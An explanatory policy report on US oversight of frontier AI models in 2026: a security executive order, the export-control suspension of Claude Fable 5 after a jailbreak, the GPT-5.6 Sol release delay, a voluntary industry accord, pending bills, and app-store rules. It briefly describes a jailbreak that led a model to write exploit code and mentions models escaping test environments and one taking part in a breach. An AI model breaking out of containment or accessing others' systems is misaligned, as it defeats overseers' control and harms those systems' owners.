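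In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which gave officials a reason to want more review before release. Anthropic let only selected organizations use the model, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar one.

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Technology companies took this as a plan for government approval. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly reassured them the next day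 that the administration wanted to empower innovators.

### The order that Trump signed on June 2

From late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed the wording of an order with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. A source told TechCentral.ie that the office's lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the draft had not gone through the usual consultation among federal agencies.

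President Trump invited company leaders to a signing of the order on May 21, then postponed it the same day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). The draft order made reviews voluntary and ruled out licensing, but Sacks feared that the reviews might one day become mandatory.

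Trump signed a revised version of the AI executive order on June 2. The leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before launch, and the final order cut this to about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the full text of order 14409. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review system. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. The three agencies also had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable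 a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

If a company wants to let a few banks and software firms try its new model from September 1, government testers could have it from August 2. The testers' 30 days end when these partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage should last.

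Unlike drug review, the order sets no standard that a covered model must meet, and a developer may release the model whatever the tests find. The order is therefore not approval regulation in Carpenter's sense. The benchmark used to determine which models are covered measures only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. On the day of the signing, Sacks cited this clause as proof that the order was not an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 leaves intact any authority that federal departments already have under other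 laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days after the signing.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

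Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

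At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including American companies that were using them to find their own security flaws.

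The letter relied on two features of export law. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the extension of these controls to AI models unprecedented. The extension may not be lawful in every case. When someone abroad asks a hosted model a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border, and Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything.

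#### The evidence against the model

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

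Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit the flaw. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers, at least for this method. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published its own assessment.

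A better argument for caution is that the safeguards were all that kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. A minor bypass found within three days might have been a sign that a more serious one would follow. Officials who thought so could reasonably have asked for more testing. But more testing didn't necessarily require Anthropic to withdraw the product from all customers within hours, and the letter didn't include a test the company could pass to release it again.

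#### What changed before the model returned

Anthropic's staff met officials by video over the next two weeks to discuss specific security issues, according to News Times (2026). On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before going offline for nearly three weeks, returned on July 1.

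Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried the method 69 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

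The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop expects it to make defensive security work with Fable 5 even harder. So the episode left legitimate users with a lasting disadvantage, while its benefit depends on whether the blocked method was dangerous.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It would provide earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government tests. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

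1. How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does the method work?
3. How little skill and effort does it take?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's method would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A scale written by the companies will tend to reflect their view of what counts as serious. But this scale would have given the developers and the government something specific to argue about in June, when they had no agreed standard for when to act.

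In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but that this action had not followed such a process. It also argued that no developer could launch a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. This is a strong argument, because AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

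### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable. Two White House offices asked the company to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

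OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview and shared the participants' names with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

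OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

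On July 7 the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a wide launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the models came out on July 9. The public had waited 13 days, which is short compared with drug review but would be a long delay for a company if its rivals released a competing model in the meantime.

The review covered only who outside the company could use the model, so it did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part during an internal test. The breach ended on July 13, four days after the launch.

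### What the agencies had in place by August

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when the White House invited companies to a briefing on August 4. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained that the reviews so far were inconsistent and hoped the framework would fix this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

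The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders don't know what score makes a model "covered", what the testers look for, or what happens if they find it. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and pointed out that companies without an invitation would have to decide whether to join a system they had not seen.

Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release the White House's AI framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts might have to stay secret but asks for the standards, structure and procedures to be made public. It also argues that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller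 and open-source developers.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for the documents. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House replied that national security tests can contain classified information, and a spokesperson added that it would not necessarily publicize unclassified material either. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

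Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, which developers could otherwise train for and attackers might learn from, but it is much harder to justify for the rules. The government could state how long a review takes, who decides, what kinds of result could lead to a restriction and how a company can respond, without revealing the questions. The FDA keeps many of a company's trade secrets confidential while publishing the standard a drug must meet.

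#### A small testing center

CAISI, which had the most experience testing frontier models, has only a secondary role under the order. The three agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Department, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name. Görgen argues that moving evaluation towards the intelligence agencies is the deepest break with the FDA model. Intelligence agencies, unlike the FDA, keep their work secret by default.

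The center has also struggled to do its job. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, though others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

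The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and slightly more than the FDA collects in fees from two new drug applications. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### Was this licensing in disguise?

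Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system. He opposes an FDA for AI, which he thinks would invite political favoritism. Yet *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) considers the government's 2026 practice worse than an FDA in some ways. The FDA follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. In the two June cases, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

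The table compares those cases with the review of a new drug.

| | New drug | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped the release | A law that requires approval | An export control letter | A request from the White House |
| Public standard | Safe and effective for the use on the label | None | None |
| Reasons | A written list of deficiencies | A risk of diversion, without details | Security concerns |
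| Deadline for a decision | About 10 months after filing | None | None |
| The company's options | A hearing, then the courts | Private talks or a licence application | Private talks |

Londoño also argues that the Fable 5 case showed companies that they would probably face retaliation if they refused to take part in tests. But Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch, and the Commerce Department acted against it anyway. These facts better support the conclusion that cooperation offers developers little protection when the government has not committed to a standard.

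The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the left. The think tank sees OpenAI's consent, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, as a response to an implicit threat. It worries that an administration could give its political allies early access, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's goes on sale. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was already in a legal fight with the company, which makes the suspicion of bias harder to dismiss. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted for political reasons, but it shows why a regulator needs to give reasons that others can check.

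The government had serious reasons to act. It wanted to keep advanced hacking tools away from criminals and hostile states (Fortune, 2026), and Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Congress had not passed a law for such cases, so officials used the powers they had. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models, according to Görgen. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

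Officials have said less about how they reached their decisions. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the action against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He may well be right about the law, but a review by several agencies might have shown beforehand that weaker models could do the same things, or that Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones.

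Londoño is right that the reviews had no standards, stated reasons or appeals. "Licensing" is only partly accurate, because no rule required developers to ask permission. The reviews also lacked a main benefit of approval regulation, which is that it makes companies produce evidence. The government could stop a model, but developers didn't know what evidence would satisfy it, so they had little reason to produce more.

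### The September accord and the December 31 deadline

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. Warnings from former employees added to public concern shortly before the November elections. On September 29, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

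The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether models enter systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

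The accord is broader than the June order, which dealt only with hacking and mainly with the weeks before release. It is weaker in one respect, because the government itself doesn't test anything. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also doesn't say who the auditors should be or what they must test.

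The accord still changed the administration's direction. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, by Eastland, reports that Sacks had dismissed outside model assessments as "pseudoscience" and that officials distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slower AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators, so the accord meant less change for them than for companies that had not.

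On December 3 officials met the signatories' representatives and set deadlines. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put the internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

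The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have adopted minimum internal standards for their controls. They could use that month to learn how each company's monitoring works, but a company could also choose an auditor first and then write standards that it already meets. Suppose an auditor finds in February that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to enter other systems. The auditor would tell the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the company released its next model without fixing it, it would break its promise but face no penalty under the accord.

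The signatories accepted that turning these commitments into law might make sense later. Democrats will control Congress from January and want binding rules, which some Republicans may support, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Several bills already before Congress would require some form of outside review.

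## What would the bills before Congress require?

Five of these bills would give an outside body a formal role in deciding whether a frontier model is released to the public. None had become law by December 4, 2026. They differ most on whether a company needs permission before releasing a model and what happens if the reviewers are late.

The oldest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. The Department of Energy would run a program to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, partly by red-teaming. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that no such model could go on sale until it met the program's safety criteria. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence,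 describes a milder rule in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Developers would have to give the department their data, weights and architecture before deployment, and the department would use them to advise Congress. The penalty fits MIRI's account better. Nextgov reports that it is $1 million a day for deploying a model without having taken part in the program, so a company that took part and did badly might owe nothing.

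Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The benchmark in the June executive order measures only hacking. MeriTalk reports that a company could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

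Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system, in which no company could release an advanced model without approval (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated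 AI research.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, relies more on the companies. They would publish their own safety plans, independent verifiers would check them, and the commerce secretary could step in during an emergency.

| Bill | Models covered | Reviewer | When | What could stop a model | Review clock | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
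| Hawley-Blumenthal | Over 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Before deployment | Failure to take part or, on Nextgov's account, to meet safety criteria | – | $1 million a day |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered" foundation models | NSA | Before release and after substantial modifications | Failure to carry out NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | – |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers and a Commerce Department regulator | Before release | Lack of approval | – | – |
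| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | – | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Independent verifiers | Annual audits; emergency orders at any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | – | Civil or criminal penalties for defying an order |

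A dash means that published accounts, such as those by Nextgov, MeriTalk, and Hashim and colleagues, do not give the term, although the bill may contain one. These accounts also do not describe an appeal process for any of the five bills. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but do not explain there what form it would take.

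Daily fines may not deter the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the Hawley-Blumenthal fine would cost it less than 1% of revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Its penalties are higher, reaching $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A fine of $20 million a day would cost the same company about 15% of its revenue.

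### What the FRONTIER Act's definitions would do

The original text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition only covers cases where the model does this by helping someone with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

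The bill's safety standard resembles the FDA's. A developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Verifiers would have no record to help them tell 1% from 3%, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

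The definition also excludes information, but only if people can already find it outside foundation models. A developer might therefore struggle to defend a release by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June.

The commerce secretary's emergency power may be broader than it sounds. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the secretary would have to show that a catastrophic risk exists now, but not that a catastrophe is about to happen. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

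The bill also counts loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, however little damage it causes. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify if the model was above the compute threshold.

That threshold is the weakest part of the bill. Officials would review it at least every two years and could raise it, but the section on updates does not let them lower it as algorithms improve. Jared Kaplan said in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not cover those models.

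### Permission first, or power to block

The MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release an advanced model without approval, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The FRONTIER Act would let developers decide whether to release a model according to their own safety plans. The commerce secretary could overrule a developer only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The difference between requiring a regulator's approval and letting a secretary block a model matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes gives useful advice about growing a dangerous virus, but they can't tell whether a beginner could follow it. A regulator whose approval is required can refuse until the company runs an uplift trial to find out. A secretary who can only block a model has to decide whether the existing evidence justifies an order, and the company has less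 reason to run a trial, since the results might justify one.

A power to block releases also depends on officials learning about the danger in time. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the company, where they would see test results before a release. If the evaluators were good and the secretary were willing to act, this might work much like required approval. Without evaluators inside the company, an order may come after the release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

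Blocking has the advantage of forcing the government to act openly. To stop a model, the secretary must issue an order based on a finding, which a court can examine. Where approval is required, officials can stop a model by doing nothing, and a company may not know whether they are being careful, slow or vindictive. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The act would improve on that approach if it forced officials to publish a standard and give reasons, neither of which they did in June.

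The American AI Security Act falls between the two. Every covered model would go through a review, and the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead without them if the NSA ran out of time.

Anthropic has moved towards supporting a government power to block releases. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's outline six weeks later included a power for the government to block releases.

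### When the reviewer runs late

Suppose a company finishes a hosted model and gives it to reviewers on day 0. On day 25 the model breaks into a test copy of the software that controls a power grid. The reviewers then need until day 75 to find out whether the company's safeguards would stop a customer from using the model to do the same. The MONITOR column is based on the assumption that the model stays unreleased if the review is late, as a drug does at the FDA.

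| Day | American AI Security Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The NSA receives the model and the company's test results | The company applies for approval |
| 25 | Testers see the model attack the grid software | Testers see the same attack |
| 30 | The first period ends and the NSA takes its extension | The company waits |
| 60 | The extension ends with the review unfinished | The company waits |
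| 61 | The company may release the model | The company still may not release it |
| 75 | Testers find that the safeguards fail, two weeks after release | Testers find that the safeguards fail, and the regulator refuses approval |

If the testers had instead found on day 75 that the safeguards worked, customers would have had a safe model two weeks earlier under the American AI Security Act. This is the argument for the Act's deadline, and it is stronger if most models are safe and reviewers are often slow.

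The NSA would probably not let the deadline pass after seeing the attack on day 25. It could recommend on day 59 that the model refuse all questions about industrial control systems. The company would then have to add that filter before release, even though the filter would also block engineers who maintain power plants. A permissive default can lead a cautious agency to make crude recommendations because it has no time to work out precise ones.

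American drug law had a similar default when the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by missing the deadline. An AI law should at least start the clock only when the agency has working access to the model and all the required documents. Otherwise a company could use up much of the 30 days by answering questions slowly.

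Staffing matters as much as the deadline. Suppose the NSA has three teams and each needs 30 days per model, so they can together finish about 36 reviews a year. If companies submit 48 models and substantial modifications a year, and can release them once the deadline passes, about a quarter would eventually be released without a finished review. If companies had to wait for approval, the backlog after one year would be 12 reviews, or four months of work. Congress could limit either problem by paying for more testers, and charging companies fees, as the FDA does, would make the budget grow with the number of submissions.

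A better rule would make the default for late reviews depend on early test results. The agency could run a short set of danger tests in the first two weeks. If the full review then ran late, a model with low danger scores could go on sale, while one that had broken into grid software during the tests would stay unreleased until the review was finished.

### State laws and the revised FRONTIER Act

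Much of the argument over the FRONTIER Act has been about its limits on state regulation. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws on how companies build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

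Trahan has since revised the bill. According to her summary, dated November 19, the new version would override only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined the revised version, so the change may lose the bill Republican support. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would both let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws.

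Supporters of the FRONTIER Act defend its flexibility. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because the technology changes too fast. Gottheimer disagrees about who should test models. He thinks outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

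In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff says that without common rules, companies that put safety first risk falling behind competitors, so voluntary promises are hard to sustain. Maloy argues that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

Sympathetic critics see gaps in the bills. MIRI points out that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require disclosure before training or internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three latest proposals, but most of it would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would apply from about September 2028. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately after passage.

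### What could pass after January

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The American AI Security Act is before two House committees. The original FRONTIER Act is before one, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

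Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override it, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

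Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before developers release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require federal approval for each high-risk system and a charter for every AI company, renewed every ten years. Congress itself would have to grant the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders plans to bring back a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Gottheimer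 expects narrower measures on national security and critical infrastructure to be easier to pass first.

Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump's appointees would run the new system until January 2029. A commerce secretary who opposed regulation could decline to issue any emergency orders, and models would go through by default if the NSA fell behind. Under the MONITOR Act, however, new models would stay off the market until officials approved them, so an administration that wanted them released would have to take responsibility for approving them.

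## What have app stores done about harmful AI apps?

Apple and Google can keep an AI app out of their stores without a new law. Both ban apps that undress people in photographs, yet in January 2026 investigators found dozens of these apps in each store. That same month, Apple privately threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it was producing sexual images of real people. These two cases are good tests of how well app review works for AI apps.

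### What the rules say about AI

Apple and Google hold developers responsible for whatever their apps' AI produces, and apply their ordinary rules on content, age and privacy to it. Their published rules include no separate approval process for AI apps. The table draws on Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, Google's *AI-Generated Content* and later notices from both companies.

| Subject | Apple | Google |
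|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Apps must filter objectionable material and, since October 2026, explicitly prevent and remove intimate images of people who did not consent, including AI images | Apps must prevent their AI from producing content that the store bans |
| Complaints | Users must be able to report content and block abusive accounts | Users must be able to report content without leaving the app |
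| Age | The developer answers a questionnaire that determines the rating | Every app needs a rating |
| Personal data | Apps need explicit permission before they share it with another company's AI | Rules on disclosure, consent and limited use also apply to another company's AI |

Google's policy applies to apps built around a chatbot and to apps that generate images, voices or video. It exempts apps that only summarize documents and apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as email apps that suggest drafts. Google's examples of banned output include recordings for scams, deceptive election content and malicious code. But neither company's rules require developers to measure how often their AI produces such material, or specify what rate would be too high.

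Apple's rule on personal data dates from November 2025 and was the first in its guidelines to mention AI companies, according to Cult of Mac. If a diary app sends users' entries to an outside AI company for a summary, for example, it must tell users what it sends and who receives it, and get their agreement first. Reviewers enforce this. *My App Review Rejection*, a first-time developer's post on Apple's developer forum, quotes a rejection notice that lists these requirements. Another developer complains in *iOS App Review* that the same rejection kept coming back despite every improvement. The rule suits app review because a reviewer can see whether the app asks for permission.

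The rule may also help Apple's own products. An app that uses Apple's on-device model sends no data to an outside AI company, so it doesn't need the extra permission. That protects privacy but also gives developers a reason to choose Apple's model over a rival's. The rule came as Apple was preparing a new version of Siri that would rely partly on Google's Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* announces that Apple has since begun to let other companies' apps work with that assistant.

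Age ratings depend heavily on what developers tell the store. Since November 16, 2026, Apple has asked developers whether their apps include a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Any such app gets a minimum rating of 18+. Every developer must answer by January 12, 2027.

Apple says that in 2025 it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures don't separate out AI apps or show how many harmful apps got through.

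### Apps that undress people

404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look harmless in the App Store but advertise elsewhere that they can make sexual images. In 2024, for example, a reporter saw a Reddit ad for an app that swaps faces in videos. The ad suggested that users could take videos from their "favorite website" and showed a site that looked exactly like Pornhub but had a different name. A reviewer who checks only the app and its store description could easily miss that the app is promoted for sexual images.

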